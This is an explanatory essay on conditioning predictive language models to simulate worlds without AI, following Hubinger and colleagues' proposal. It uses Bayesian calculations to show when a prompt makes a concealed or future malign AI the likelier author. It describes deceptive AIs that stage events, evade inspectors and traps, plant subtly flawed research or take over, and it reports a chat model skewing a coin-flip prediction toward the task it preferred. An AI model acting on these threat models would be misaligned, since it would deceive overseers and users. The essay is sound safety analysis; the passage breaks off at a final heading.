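# Hidden and future AIs in a predictor's model of worlds without AI

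## How a predictor explains the text it is shown

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train it on a vast collection of documents, adjusting it to assign a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A user can then give the trained model a *prompt*, draw a next token according to the model's probabilities, add that token to the text, and repeat the process to extend the prompt into a longer document.

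Some AI safety researchers want to use language models only for this skill. The user would write a prompt describing a world in which nobody has built advanced AI, and the model would continue it with what people in that world would most likely write, such as the results of years of research. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) worked out this idea in detail in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, for tasks up to the level of what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Their recurring example is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. They call the approach the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of such models.

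That safety depends on the predicted author being a person. A model that predicts well may put some probability on the author being an AI that the prompt does not mention. Much of the paper is about when that happens and what a careful user could do about it.

### From the world to the text

Here, a *predictor* is a model that outputs its estimate of the most likely continuation of the text so far. Doing this well takes more than knowledge of word order. If a letter begins "The house is still standing, but we lost the barn," the next sentence depends on whether there was a fire or a flood, who is writing to whom, and in what century. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) recounts Jacob Andreas's 2022 argument that training texts are evidence about whatever caused them, and that the most efficient way to compress them may be to encode their writers' knowledge, beliefs and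 intentions. Hubinger and colleagues argue that because what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, a highly capable model would also need some picture of those surroundings, detailed near the writer and coarser further away.

The *camera* is the link between the world and the data. The term comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which describes a predictor trained on footage of a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing its picture in front of the lens, the footage looks the same as if nothing had happened, so the predictor outputs the same frames in both cases. A language model's camera is the whole process by which people write things, some of the writing reaches the internet, and a developer scrapes it, filters it and cuts it into tokens. The user has no way to ask about anything this process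 never picks up. The predictor even has to infer a document's date, because training texts do not arrive in chronological order.

On this picture, the predictor first works backwards from the text to the *hidden states* of the world (everything the camera does not record directly) that could have produced it, then forwards from those states to what the camera would record next. This describes what the model computes without specifying how. In an exchange with a reader under the forum version of Hubinger and colleagues' paper, a co-author wrote that he did not expect a network to contain literal backward inference, and that the idea was a conceptual aid.

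Small experiments give the handle some support. Researchers generate sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves among a few hidden states and emits a token at each move. They use this process because they can compute exactly what an ideal observer would believe about the current state. Let the row vector $\eta$ hold the observer's probabilities for the states, and let the matrix $T^{(z)}$ hold, for each current state and next state, the probability of making that move and emitting token $z$. On seeing $z$, the observer replaces $\eta$ with $\eta T^{(z)}$, rescaled to sum to one. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) uses this set-up. According to *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), Shai and colleagues first showed in 2024 that a small transformer (the usual architecture for language models), trained only to predict the next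 token, represents these beliefs linearly in its internal activations.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moved the test closer to ordinary language by planting a hidden variable with eight values in the text. A linear readout from the trained model recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs. Its R², the share of variance explained, was about 0.08 higher than that of a readout from a control model, which had seen the eight states just as often but had not learned how one constrains the next. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests large models that are given such sequences in the prompt, where the rival explanation is a shortcut that uses only the last few tokens. These results make inference over hidden causes a reasonable description of what next-token training produces, but eight planted states are far simpler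 than a whole world, and the results do not show which causes a large model considers.

### Showing a report without fixing the fact

Prompting a predictor conditions it on the prompt. The predictor rules out the possible worlds in which that text did not appear in the data and predicts the continuation from the rest. Conditioning on a later event can also change the probability of earlier ones. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, learning that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow makes it very likely that the treasure is in the ground today.

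An *observation conditional* is a condition that the user imposes by showing the predictor an observation, such as a document, rather than by fixing a fact about the world. For example, a user can prompt the predictor with a newspaper report in which officials confirm that no advanced AI exists, but cannot set the number of AIs to zero. Every world in which such a report appears remains possible, including worlds where the officials are mistaken or lying, or where something has deceived them. A date and a web address help identify the source, but they are also text that somebody could have faked. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) describes the mapping from states of the world to language as lossy and many-to-many, so one text fits many states.

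Hubinger and colleagues ran into this with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. When they gave it the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" in front of the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center), it wrote an introduction claiming to offer a full solution. The longer heading had selected for documents whose authors claim to have solved the problem. They could not tell from that claim whether the model would give its best attempt at a solution.

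Directly setting "no other AIs" as a fact would require access to the predictor's internal picture of the world. The authors would welcome tools that could do this, but they expect such tools to be about as hard to build as a solution to the problem in Christiano's report, and they designed their proposal to work without them.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

How the predictor should divide its probability among the surviving worlds follows from Bayes' rule, which an everyday case shows well enough. Somebody is reading restaurant reviews online and wonders whether a customer or the owner wrote the one at the top. Suppose owners write 5% of the reviews on the site. This is the *prior*, the probability before looking at the text, and as odds it is 1 to 19. The review turns out to be ecstatic. Suppose 60% of owners' reviews are ecstatic and 10% of customers' are. These are the *likelihoods*: the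 probability of the observation if a given explanation is true. The rule multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of the likelihoods:

$$\frac{P(\text{owner}\mid\text{text})}{P(\text{customer}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{P(\text{owner})}{P(\text{customer})}\times\frac{P(\text{text}\mid\text{owner})}{P(\text{text}\mid\text{customer})}=\frac{1}{19}\times\frac{0.6}{0.1}=\frac{6}{19}$$

The result is the *posterior*, the probability after looking. Odds of 6 to 19 make it 24% likely that the owner wrote the review.

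Now suppose the review ends with the line "I have no connection to the owner." This would rule out the owner if it were known to be true, but the predictor is shown only that someone wrote it, so the same multiplication applies. A denial is evidence of honesty only if honest authors are more likely to write it than dishonest ones. If one ecstatic customer in a hundred adds such a line, and one in twenty owners posing as customers does, the odds that the owner wrote the review rise fivefold to 30 to 19, or 61%.

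### A journal from a world without chip factories

Among the conditions that Hubinger and colleagues suggest is a disaster that destroys the factories where advanced chips come from, which would set AI development back for years. Imagine a prompt along these lines. It opens with reports from several newspapers about the destruction. Then come pages from a research journal, published in that world some years later, and the last page carries the title of an article on alignment with the text missing. The predictor has to supply the article, and the article depends on how these pages came to exist. There are at least four explanations it may weigh:

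- People wrote the pages. The factories are gone, the researchers carried on, and one of them wrote the missing article.
- An AI that nobody has noticed already exists in that world, and it wrote the pages or arranged for people to write them. This is a *concealed AI*, one that leaves no sign of itself in the observations in the prompt. If the prompt is improbable enough on ordinary causes, below a level known as the floor, a concealed AI explains it better.
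- An AI from a later time is responsible. It planted the pages where a data collector would find them, or it runs a simulation in which the whole scene takes place, data collection included. When a predictor comes to treat its data as simulated and its predictions follow the simulators, the term is anthropic capture.
- A computer program generates the data, and agents live in the universe that the program computes. They chose its output for the effect on whoever uses it. This possibility comes from theoretical work on the universal prior, a distribution that gives some weight to every program that could have produced the data, and more to the shorter ones.

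The pages might also be fiction, or somebody might have made them up as a prompt for a language model. Hubinger and colleagues treat these possibilities mostly as obstacles to getting useful work from the predictor, and consider them unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Nothing in the prompt contradicts any of these explanations. Each has a prior and a likelihood, hence a posterior, and the predictor's probability for a given article is an average over all of them. Writing $E_i$ for the explanations:

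$$P(\text{article}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_i P(E_i\mid\text{prompt})\;P(\text{article}\mid E_i,\text{prompt})$$

So the user sometimes receives the predictor's guess at what a less likely author would write. If the predictor assigns the concealed AI a posterior probability of 2%, about one in fifty articles the user samples is a guess at what that AI would write.

That article could do harm even if the predictor has no aims of its own. In the proposal the predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it chooses each output as the best prediction available now, never to make later predictions easier. The harm would come from the aims of the predicted author. A concealed AI that wanted to mislead the journal's readers might write what looks like excellent alignment research but includes a method that fails once people rely on it. A faithful prediction of the article would reproduce the flaw for readers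 in our world. The predictor only has to represent that such an AI could exist and what it might try, so it does not have to be superintelligent itself. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a human researcher who sincerely tries to write exactly what a malign superintelligence would write. Trusting that researcher's advice would be unwise even if the researcher had only ordinary abilities.

It is debatable how much damage a mere guess can do. A weak predictor would presumably imitate a brilliant manipulator badly, and a careful reader might catch the flaw. The authors concede that the prediction would not be exact, but plan as if looking at such an output were always fatal. They considered accepting only machine-checkable proofs as output but rejected this as a general remedy, because almost nothing people want from a powerful AI comes in a form they know how to verify, and the checking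 procedure would probably have flaws of its own. The assumption that such an output is always fatal is best read as a rule for planning, and the authors do not estimate how persuasive the text would be.

### Chat models as predictors

This account applies to a model only to the extent that "predictor" describes it well. The description best fits a *base model*, which is trained only on next-token prediction, but even then the description is a hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues list alternatives ranging from a loose collection of heuristics to an agent that predicts well in training only so that it can gain power later. Chat models such as Claude go through further training, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some responses and discourages others.

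In theory, a predictor can remain a predictor after it is fine-tuned on a reward. Korbak and colleagues, whose work the 2023 paper relies on, studied training that includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. The result approximates a Bayesian update in which the base model is the prior and the reward takes the place of the log-likelihood, so the reward acts like a very long prompt. But training might instead turn the machinery the model uses for predicting agents into an agent. Hubinger and colleagues judged the benign reading, that the model is still a predictor, "plausible, but uncertain".

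*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) draws on more evidence and finds that reading somewhat too strong. In one test, a user says they will flip a coin and ask for a probability puzzle if it lands heads, or a script for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. Claude Sonnet 4.5, completing the user's own sentence with the result, continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants it kept favouring the outcome that led to the task it prefers, while its base model mostly stayed near 50%. A chat model's preferences do not affect how a coin lands, so pure prediction cannot explain the gap. However, the paper also reports that chat models given text outside the chat format mostly continue it as a base model would, and it cites a comparison in which under 1% of a chat model's internal features were new. Marks, Lindsey and Olah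 conclude that a chat model still largely predicts a character, the Assistant, which further training has refined. From working with the models, though not from measurement, they had no sense that this view became less useful during 2025, when developers greatly scaled up the later training, but they think it could in future.

Two other papers bear on how such a model might handle the journal. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers respond less to the persona in the prompt than models trained by imitating examples. The tests centred on mathematics, where the right answer is the same whoever gives it, so the result may not mean that prompts have less influence in general. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives that next-token training should yield calibrated models, whose 70% answers are right about 70%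 of the time, and predicts that both reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning can break this calibration. In a chat model, the share of articles that read as a concealed AI's work could therefore be higher or lower than the posterior calculated above from Bayes' rule.

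## Why an unlikely prompt points to a concealed AI

The more a user wants from a predictor, the stranger the world the prompt has to describe. A report that a chip factory has closed for repairs gives no reason to suspect a hidden AI. But suppose the prompt contains reports that every major government agreed on a Monday to halt AI development, and that researchers had a complete theory of alignment by that Friday. People hardly ever achieve so much in a week, so stranger explanations, such as a hidden AI, become more plausible by comparison.

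An early version of this worry appears in the comments under Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022), a forum post that proposed describing a world that bans machine learning research for 2,000 years and then produces a textbook on alignment. A reader replied that in the most likely such world, a deceptive AI had taken over a couple of years earlier and was putting everybody through "weird dances" so that people in our world would simulate it. Jermyn asked why this was more likely than people simply behaving oddly. The answer depends on three probabilities.

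### The floor

Let $m$ be the predictor's prior odds that a concealed AI exists. Let $x$ be the probability of the condition, meaning whatever the prompt reports, if there is no such AI. The *spoofing probability* $s$ is the probability that a concealed AI, if there is one, would bring about exactly the observations in the prompt. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{a concealed AI staged it}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{it came about naturally}\mid\text{prompt})}=\frac{m\,s}{x}$$

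A concealed AI might also exist but have nothing to do with the pages. People would then have written them, so this case counts as natural here, and it barely changes the odds when $m$ is small.

With an illustrative $m=0.001$ and $s=1$, a condition with a probability of 0.01 gives odds of 1 to 10 that an AI staged it, or a 9% chance. A condition with a probability of 0.00001 gives odds of 100 to 1, or 99%. But if $s$ is 0.0001, the odds for that second condition drop to 1 to 100, or about 1%.

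| Natural probability of the condition ($x$) | $s=1$ | $s=0.01$ | $s=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.00001 | 99% | 50% | 1% |

The two explanations are equally likely when $x=ms$, so the floor is $ms$. Hubinger and colleagues set $s$ at roughly one, which makes the floor roughly the predictor's baseline probability that a malign superintelligence already exists. They note in a footnote that the floor is lower if the AI is less likely to match the observations. Because impressive research raises the odds that such an AI exists, they also expect predictors to start predicting malign superintelligences before anyone has built one.

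The probabilities in the formula are the predictor's, and the user may not know them. Suppose the predictor models international politics much better than the user does and gives some treaty or war a far lower probability. A condition that seems only mildly unlikely to the user could then be below the floor. Hubinger and colleagues think a user could guard against this for future events by first asking the predictor how likely they are, but they expect that to be much harder for altered versions of the present. They also warn that $m$ could be quite high by the time such a predictor exists, if only because nobody knows what every AI laboratory is doing.

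However, $x$ covers every ordinary way the condition could have come about. A predictor shown a brilliant alignment paper dated today might infer that the whole field started earlier and is further along. Hubinger and colleagues mention that this could limit how improbable such a scenario gets.

Here $x$ and $s$ must refer to the events in the prompt, not its exact wording. Any particular thousand-word page is extremely improbable, whoever wrote it. If a concealed AI were certain to produce that exact page, almost every prompt would be below the floor, even a cake recipe. The argument makes sense only if the AI stages the events and the reports are worded much as they would have been anyway. The improbability of the wording is then a factor in both $s$ and $x$, so it cancels.

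The formula also compares only two explanations. As Hubinger and colleagues discuss, a predictor that sees something very unlikely may conclude that the prompt is made up. Suppose this explanation has a weight of 0.01 (its prior times its likelihood). A concealed AI with $ms=0.001$ then gets at most about 9% of the posterior, however small $x$ becomes. But developers have commercial reasons to train predictors not to draw this conclusion, because a model that merely writes longer prompts is of little use. Once a predictor treats every prompt as a genuine observation, the made-up-prompt explanation no longer limits the concealed AI's share of the posterior.

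### Would an AI stage the pages?

With $m$ and $x$ fixed, the result depends only on $s$. The usual assumption that $s$ is close to one comes from *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) by James Lucassen and Evan Hubinger. They assume that the AI knows people are running simulations, wants influence over those people's world, and can foresee which conditions they would choose even in worlds where the AI does not exist. The AI then arranges events to match those conditions with probability close to one. Lucassen and Hubinger also treat a single manipulated output as fatal, as the 2023 paper does.

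We can break $s$ into three factors: the chance that the AI wants to stage human research at all, the chance that it stages the research this prompt describes, and the chance that it succeeds without leaving a trace in the observations. If these are 1 in 20, 1 in 100 and 9 in 10, then $s$ is 0.00045. A condition with a probability of 0.00001 would then carry a risk of about 4% instead of 99%. These numbers are invented, but three moderately sceptical guesses are enough to change the conclusion.

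The motive is the strangest part. In the story that Lucassen and Hubinger tell, an AI has secretly taken over its world and has whole galaxies to use. It spends a thousand years getting people to produce fake alignment research, which costs it very little. They mention several reasons why it might:

- It may suspect that it is in a simulation, however real its surroundings look. If someone outside is going to copy the research, this is its chance to influence the world outside.
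- It may reason by evidential cooperation in large worlds. This is the idea that in a big enough universe, an agent's own choice is evidence of what similar agents choose elsewhere. AIs that reason alike could each spend a little in the worlds they control and gain influence in the others.
- It may accept the logic of counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment about a coin toss. A reliable predictor asks an agent for a small sum after tails, and would have paid it a large sum after heads only if it was an agent that pays after tails. An AI that already controls its own world could likewise pay for fake research there, for the sake of worlds where it does not exist.

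All of these reasons depend on the AI caring about something beyond the world it can see. An AI that wants only to run its own galaxies has no reason to keep up a pretence for a thousand years. The last two reasons also require the AI to give weight to outcomes its actions cannot cause. Hubinger and colleagues grant that many malign superintelligences would probably not care about fooling us, but answer that the danger exists as long as some would and the predictor knows it. This shows that the risk is above zero, but the floor on that risk is proportional to the share of such AIs that would try to fool us, so it matters whether that share is half or one in ten thousand.

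A high $m$ and a high $s$ are also hard to justify together. An undisclosed model at a competing laboratory is reasonably likely, but it cannot make governments sign treaties, and any attempt to stage events would risk exposing it. Only an AI that has effectively taken over already could stage world events easily, and such an AI is much less likely to exist unnoticed. An estimate of the floor should therefore assume the same kind of AI for both numbers.

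In a comment under Lucassen and Hubinger's post, Jermyn questioned the assumption that the AI can foresee the condition. If the AI has to guess and is right only with probability $p$, the evidence for a concealed AI is $p$ to $x$ instead of 1 to $x$, and this ratio can be less than one. He suggested drawing up ten equally good conditions and choosing one at random, so that the AI could guess right at most one time in ten. There might even be a thousand different weather patterns that would each shift politics slightly in a useful direction.

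Lucassen replied that randomizing gives no advantage. In his example, four helpful events are mutually exclusive, and each has a natural probability of 1/8. An AI that stages one of them matches the user's random choice a quarter of the time, so the evidence for a concealed AI is 1/4 to 1/8, a factor of two. If the user instead shows the predictor only that one of the four happened, the natural probability is 1/2 and the AI can make sure of it, so the factor is again two. In general, with $K$ such events of probability $q$ each, the factor is $1/(Kq)$ either way. Jermyn accepted this and concluded that a user should impose the least specific condition that works. Lucassen still wanted a more rigorous proof before giving up on randomizing, because his example was simple.

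His reply deals with the dice but leaves much of Jermyn's original point unanswered. It assumes that the AI knows the list and spends all its effort on it. An AI unsure whether people would ask for alignment research, a cure for a disease or a better battery would have to divide its effort among all of these, and many of the scenarios exclude one another because its world has only one history. The published proposals do make guessing easier, because anyone can read which conditions researchers favour. Even so, the arguments for an $s$ close to one support using it as a worst case for careful planning, not as an estimate.

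### Simulating a plan or carrying it out

Lucassen and Hubinger keep assuming the worst case and ask when using the predictor would still be worthwhile. They use "simulating" a plan to mean prompting the predictor with a world where the plan has worked and copying the results. Jermyn told a sceptical reader that he only meant a model that can predict observations as if from a simulation, so the word implies nothing about how the predictor works inside.

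Let $n$ be the predictor's prior probability that the world is free of a manipulative AI, and $c$ the plan's natural chance of success. The prior odds are then $m=(1-n)/n$. If people simply carry out the plan, it works with probability $c$. If they simulate it, they show the predictor that it worked. The natural worlds where this is true have a weight of $nc$. The manipulated worlds keep their full weight of $1-n$, because the AI makes sure that they match. So the chance that the results come from a natural world is

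$$P(\text{success by simulating})=\frac{nc}{nc+1-n}$$

This is greater than $c$ when $n>nc+1-n$, that is, when

$$n>\frac{1}{2-c}$$

The threshold is just over one half for a plan with almost no chance of success, two thirds for a plan with an even chance, and 91% for a plan with a 90% chance. Carrying out a good plan is better than simulating, because simulating adds a risk and a good plan leaves little room for improvement. Lucassen and Hubinger guessed in 2022 that simulating was the better choice for people at the time, unless they had a really good plan or had to include training data so recent that $n$ fell below one half.

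The gains from simulating a plan can look enormous. With $n$ at 0.999, a plan with a 1% chance in reality succeeds 91% of the time when simulated. A plan with a chance of 0.00001 rises to about 1%, a thousandfold improvement, even though 99% of the outputs would come from a manipulative AI. Simulation still scores better under the formula because it is compared only with carrying out the same plan in reality, which would almost certainly fail.

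Lucassen and Hubinger therefore add a stricter test, which compares simulating with the best alternative. Simulating succeeds with odds of $x/m$. If another strategy succeeds with odds $O$, nobody should impose a condition with a probability below $m\times O$. With $m=0.001$ and an alternative that works 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the limit is about 0.0001. If the alternative works 90% of the time, the limit is 0.009. They stress that a sensible user would stay far above this limit, because a small forecasting error near it would be disastrous. One alternative is to stop simulating and let events run their course. As successful simulations improve the outlook, stopping becomes more attractive, so a user following the method would never simulate forever.

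A second calculation deals with deadlines. In this example, a plan for solving alignment will take 35 years on average and dangerous AI will arrive in 25, each with a standard deviation of five years. If the two dates vary independently, the gap between them averages ten years with a standard deviation of about seven, so alignment comes first only 8% of the time. If simulated research brought the plan forward by ten years, the chance would rise to 50%. On these numbers it would be worth accepting any risk of manipulation below 84%, a threshold that is high almost entirely because the starting chance of success is so low.

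Both calculations count only the chance of success, so a plan that fails in reality counts as exactly as bad as a manipulated output. It would often be less bad, because people can try something else after a research programme fails, whereas Lucassen and Hubinger assume that they get no further chance after a manipulated output. Simulating a plan and carrying it out also produce different things. A simulated plan only has to get a solution written down, even if it ruins every chance of using the solution in the simulated world. But the user can bring back only text, not a political agreement or the judgement of a well-trained generation of researchers.

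### Getting more research out of more samples

If one prompt cannot safely ask for much, the user might split the request across several prompts. Suppose a plan needs two independent results, each with a natural chance of 1%, and $m$ is again 0.001. A single prompt that reports both results has an $x$ of 0.0001, and only 9% of its outputs come from a natural world. If the user asks for each result in a separate prompt, 91% of each prompt's outputs come from a natural world, so both outputs are natural 83% of the time.

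Splitting does not always help. Lucassen and Hubinger consider a plan with an easy step that works 90% of the time and a hard one that works 10% of the time. With $n$ at 0.9, simulating both steps in one prompt succeeds 45% of the time. Using two separate prompts succeeds 42% of the time, and carrying out the easy step while simulating the hard one succeeds 43% of the time. Carrying out both steps in reality succeeds 9% of the time. Under their formulas, separate prompts beat a joint one when the two steps' chances of success and $m$ add up to less than one. Splitting therefore helps when the steps are unlikely, and it only works if neither prompt has to contain the other's results.

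Much research does depend on earlier results. Jermyn's sequel, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022), considers asking a predictor for the next five years of alignment research, then showing it a world where that research exists today and asking for five more years. He rejects the idea because research that suddenly appears "almost guarantees" that a powerful AI is involved. If each batch independently has a 1% chance of existing this early by ordinary means, then with $m=0.001$ and $s=1$, the risk of a concealed AI is 9% for a prompt with one batch, 91% with two, and 99.9% with three. Each added batch makes the ordinary explanation less likely but not the AI explanation, because an AI that was there from the start could have staged all of them.

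But Hubinger and colleagues expect the predictor to conclude eventually, and correctly, that a predictive model like itself wrote the research. They do not find this reassuring, because the predictor may not think the most likely model of that kind is safe. They think this problem rules out most versions of factored cognition, an approach that splits a hard question among many model calls and passes the answers between them.

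The remaining option is to cover more topics. Jermyn suggests generating many versions of an alignment forum five years from now, steering some towards neglected topics and asking the predicted researchers what they wish they had worked on instead. People can use the answers to write better questions, since he sees no problem in asking questions one after another. The problem arises when the prompt presents the earlier answers as part of the world. This approach could achieve a lot if alignment divides into many problems that people can solve in parallel, but not if it needs one long chain of thought. In that case, the user would have to make AI less likely over a longer period. Asking for a later date is not enough to do that. Jermyn thinks a future 50 years away has a decent chance of containing a deceptive AI, even if the prompt imposes no other condition.

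Drawing more samples also raises the risk of getting one from a deceptive AI. If each sample independently has probability $p$ of coming from such an AI, the user should expect to get one after about $1/p$ samples. With $p$ at 1%, the chance of at least one deceptive sample is about 10% after ten samples and 63% after a hundred. If one is enough for disaster, the user has to keep the number of samples well below $1/p$.

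Taking more samples does not increase the risk if either all of them come from a concealed AI or none do. Suppose the user thinks there is a 1% chance that a concealed AI is behind the samples, but the predictor has worked out the answer and is certain one way or the other. Then a thousand samples carry the same 1% risk as one. Lucassen and Hubinger explain that the more certain the predictor is compared with the user, the more correlated the samples are from the user's point of view. This correlation does not reduce the risk from any single sample.

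A clever AI could also work against this by keeping its presence off the internet, which could leave the predictor unsure whether the AI exists without lowering the average probability. Each sample would then be an independent draw, and the user would again need about $1/p$ samples. Lucassen and Hubinger consider it a central open question how much a predictor could learn about an AI that is trying to hide while it steers events.

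Hubinger and colleagues also consider taking a majority vote over similar samples. If $p$ is small, a bad answer will usually lose. But the vote doesn't help if just producing the bad sample is a catastrophe, for example because the predicted AI would try to hack the computer running the predictor.

### Accepting only proofs

All of this assumes that the user cannot tell good research from sabotage. A machine-checkable proof, written formally enough for a simple program to verify each step, seems to remove this difficulty because its validity does not depend on who wrote it.

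For that to work, the checking has to happen in our world, because a concealed AI could stage any successful check described in the prompt. One of the prompts in Jermyn's first post describes Alice, who has solved 47 open problems in mathematics and alignment. Three proof checkers and seven respected researchers have confirmed her solutions. Jermyn points out that Alice could be an AI that has taken over the world and manipulated both the researchers and the checkers. He proposes asking Alice for some of the proofs and running them through a checker that people in our world have built. If the proofs hold up, Alice can do the mathematics, but she may still be dishonest, since a deceptive AI could also supply correct proofs.

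The stronger remedy is to use only the checked proof. A user who writes down the theorem in advance and sends the proof unread to the checking program learns only whether the program accepted it. If the checker is sound, a malign author can do very little harm through that result. For a well-posed mathematical question, this is a good defence even when a predicted AI almost certainly wrote the output, so the floor hardly matters.

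The scheme is poorly suited to alignment research because the user would need a formal statement of what it means for an AI system to be safe, and finding that statement is a large part of the problem. Jermyn's imagined textbook contains proofs that its methods produce aligned AI, but if its authors also chose the definitions, a valid proof could establish something other than what the reader wanted. He suggests sampling several versions of the textbook from slightly different histories and comparing them, which he expects to catch obvious failures. This would help less against a concealed AI that could stage all of those histories and put the same subtle flaw in each book.

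## What a prompt describing a world without AI can exclude

A user who wants research to read, and not only proofs to check, has to describe a world where an AI is unlikely to have written it. How well a description works depends on which kind of AI the user is worried about. People in the predicted world may know of an AI and use it openly, someone may build one later in the history that follows the prompt, or a hidden AI may exist from the start. The same condition can make an open AI almost impossible and a hidden one a thousand times more likely.

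The table compares the main proposals, assuming that the predictor takes the prompt as a genuine observation.

| Condition in the prompt | AIs that people know about | AIs that somebody builds later | A concealed AI already there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials state that no advanced AI exists | Much less likely | Little effect | No effect if the concealment is perfect |
| Only a short time passes | No effect | Less likely | More likely if the user still asks for a lot |
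| A disaster destroys the chip factories | Fewer new ones, but existing chips still work | Delayed by years | More likely, the rarer the disaster |
| Funding dries up (an "AI winter") | Existing systems remain | Delayed | More likely, but only slightly if such slumps are common |
| Nuclear war sets civilization back | Mostly gone | Delayed the longest | More likely, the rarer the war |
| The documents date from before advanced AI | Gone, if the predictor believes the date | Unlikely until the history catches up with our own time | Less likely, if the predictor believes the date |
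| Developers agree on a method that is in fact safe | More likely to be harmless | More likely to be harmless | No help against an AI older than the agreement |

### Announcing that there is no AI

The simplest prompt has officials state that no advanced AI exists. If an AI is perfectly concealed, officials know exactly what they would know in a world without AI, so they make the statement equally often in both cases. The likelihood ratio is one, and the odds of a concealed AI versus no AI do not change. The statement does make an open AI improbable, because officials hardly ever deny the existence of something everybody uses. As the probability of an open AI falls, the probability of a concealed AI rises slightly.

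A prompt can include more than an announcement. Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* describes an imagined ban on machine learning in which chips with more than 10,000 transistors are controlled substances and computers run only software that has been inspected and signed. Some people break the ban, but none of them builds human-level AI. A search that finds no AI is evidence that none exists only to the extent that it would have found one. If inspectors would catch a concealed AI nine times out of ten, a clean record cuts the odds that one exists tenfold. But an AI that can steer world events without leaving a trace can presumably get past a software inspector, so a clean record is almost no evidence against the kind of AI that matters most.

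As with the restaurant review, a denial can even make a hidden AI more likely, because people tend to investigate when they have a reason to. Suppose governments investigate rumours of a secret AI in one in a thousand worlds without one, and in one in a hundred worlds where one exists and has left a few clues. If the AI can fool the investigators, a report that they found nothing makes such an AI ten times more likely.

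A prompt might give a hidden AI a reason to reveal itself, so that its silence would be evidence that it is absent. Jermyn proposed such a trap to test whether a helpful-looking predicted researcher is really a deceptive AI. In his prompt, people have committed to hand over all military hardware and manufacturing to any AI that passes a test no human can pass. A hostile AI gains by coming forward, while a well-meaning one would not want to impose that loss. He worried that unconditional surrender would look suspicious, so he changed the offer to one from a country desperate to destroy an enemy. He could not solve the problem that an AI could commit in advance to acting only in ways too subtle for anyone to notice. The trap is also weak against a concealed AI if we make the worst-case assumption that the AI stages whatever the prompt reports. It would then stage its own silence too, so the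 silence would not be evidence of its absence, and the strange offer would only make the prompt less probable.

### Leaving less time to build one

A short time span reduces the risk from AIs that somebody might build while the predicted researchers are working. Suppose the predictor gives each year a 6% chance of producing an AI that would go on to write the article. The risk is then 27% over five years and 6% over one year.

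Asking for the same result in less time, however, raises the chance that a concealed AI staged it. Suppose the predictor's prior odds of a concealed AI are $m=0.0001$ and the spoofing probability $s$ is one. If people would get the result within five years in one world out of a hundred, the chance that a concealed AI staged it is about 1%. If they would get it within one year in only one world out of ten thousand, that chance is 50%. Shortening the time therefore protects the user only if the user also asks for less. Hubinger and colleagues point out this conflict for the extreme case of a full alignment solution.

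A short span also does not exclude AIs already in use on its first day. The user would have to remove those with another condition or choose an earlier starting date.

### A disaster large enough to stop AI

To get more years of human research, the prompt has to describe a world where AI is harder to build. Besides the loss of chip factories, Hubinger and colleagues suggest broken supply chains, a steep rise in the price of computing power, a catastrophic solar flare, or an AI winter, a period when interest and funding decline. These events have to slow AI a great deal without the predictor assigning them too low a probability, but they don't have to be desirable.

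Those two requirements conflict. A report of an AI winter would be unremarkable, but an AI winter leaves existing chips and trained models in place. Destroying the factories stops the supply of new chips, but the old ones keep running in data centres. A nuclear war, which the paper argues is "not that unlikely", could delay AI for far longer. But the scenario also needs enough safety researchers to survive and keep working for many years, and each of these conditions makes the whole report less probable.

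Suppose that before any condition, the predictor gives open or later AIs a 30% chance of writing the article and a concealed AI a 0.01% chance. The user then adds reports of a disaster that has a 0.001 probability of happening naturally, and $s$ is one. If the disaster is genuine, hardly anybody builds an AI, so open and later AIs write only 1% of the articles. The odds of a concealed AI to a genuine disaster are 0.0001 to 0.001, so the concealed AI's chance of writing the article rises to about 9%. The total risk falls from 30% to 10%, and nearly all of what remains comes from the concealed AI.

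If the disaster has a probability of 0.00001, the odds of a concealed AI rise to 10 to 1, or about 91%. The user would have done much better with a prompt that didn't mention a disaster.

The point where the condition starts to backfire is easy to find. Let $R$ be the total risk before the condition, $r$ the part that open and later AIs still contribute in worlds with a genuine disaster, and $x$ the disaster's natural probability. The total risk afterwards is $(ms+rx)/(ms+x)$, which is below $R$ only if

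$$x>\frac{ms\,(1-R)}{R-r}$$

In the example, the limit is about 0.00024, or one in four thousand, but it depends heavily on how risky the request was to begin with. For a modest request with a total risk of 1%, nearly all of it from open or later AIs, even a disaster that completely removed those AIs would be worth adding only if its probability were above about one in a hundred. A user with a fairly safe question is therefore better off not adding the destruction of chip factories to the prompt.

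This comparison treats every AI-written article as equally dangerous, although an open AI is easier to detect. If people in the predicted world use AI openly, their newspapers will mention it, and the article may even name an AI as its author. Jermyn suggests asking the predictor for observations from other people in the same world to find out whether an AI has taken over. Suppose such checks catch 90% of the articles by open or later AIs and none by the concealed one. Without the disaster, about 4% of the articles that pass are then AI-written. With the milder disaster, 9% are, even though it cuts the total risk by two thirds.

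Both results depend on setting the spoofing probability to one. If a concealed AI would stage these events only one time in a hundred, it accounts for 0.1% of the articles after the milder disaster and 9% after the rarer one. Including the disaster in the prompt is then well worthwhile in the first case and tolerable in the second.

### A safe method as a fallback

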